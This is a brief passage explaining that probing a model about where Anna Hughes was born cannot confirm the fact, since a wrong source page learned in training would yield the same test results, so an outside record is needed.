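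Even a clear positive result wouldn't establish where Anna Hughes was born, because every test would give the same result if the web page was wrong and the model learned from it. The auditor would have to check her birthplace in an outside record.
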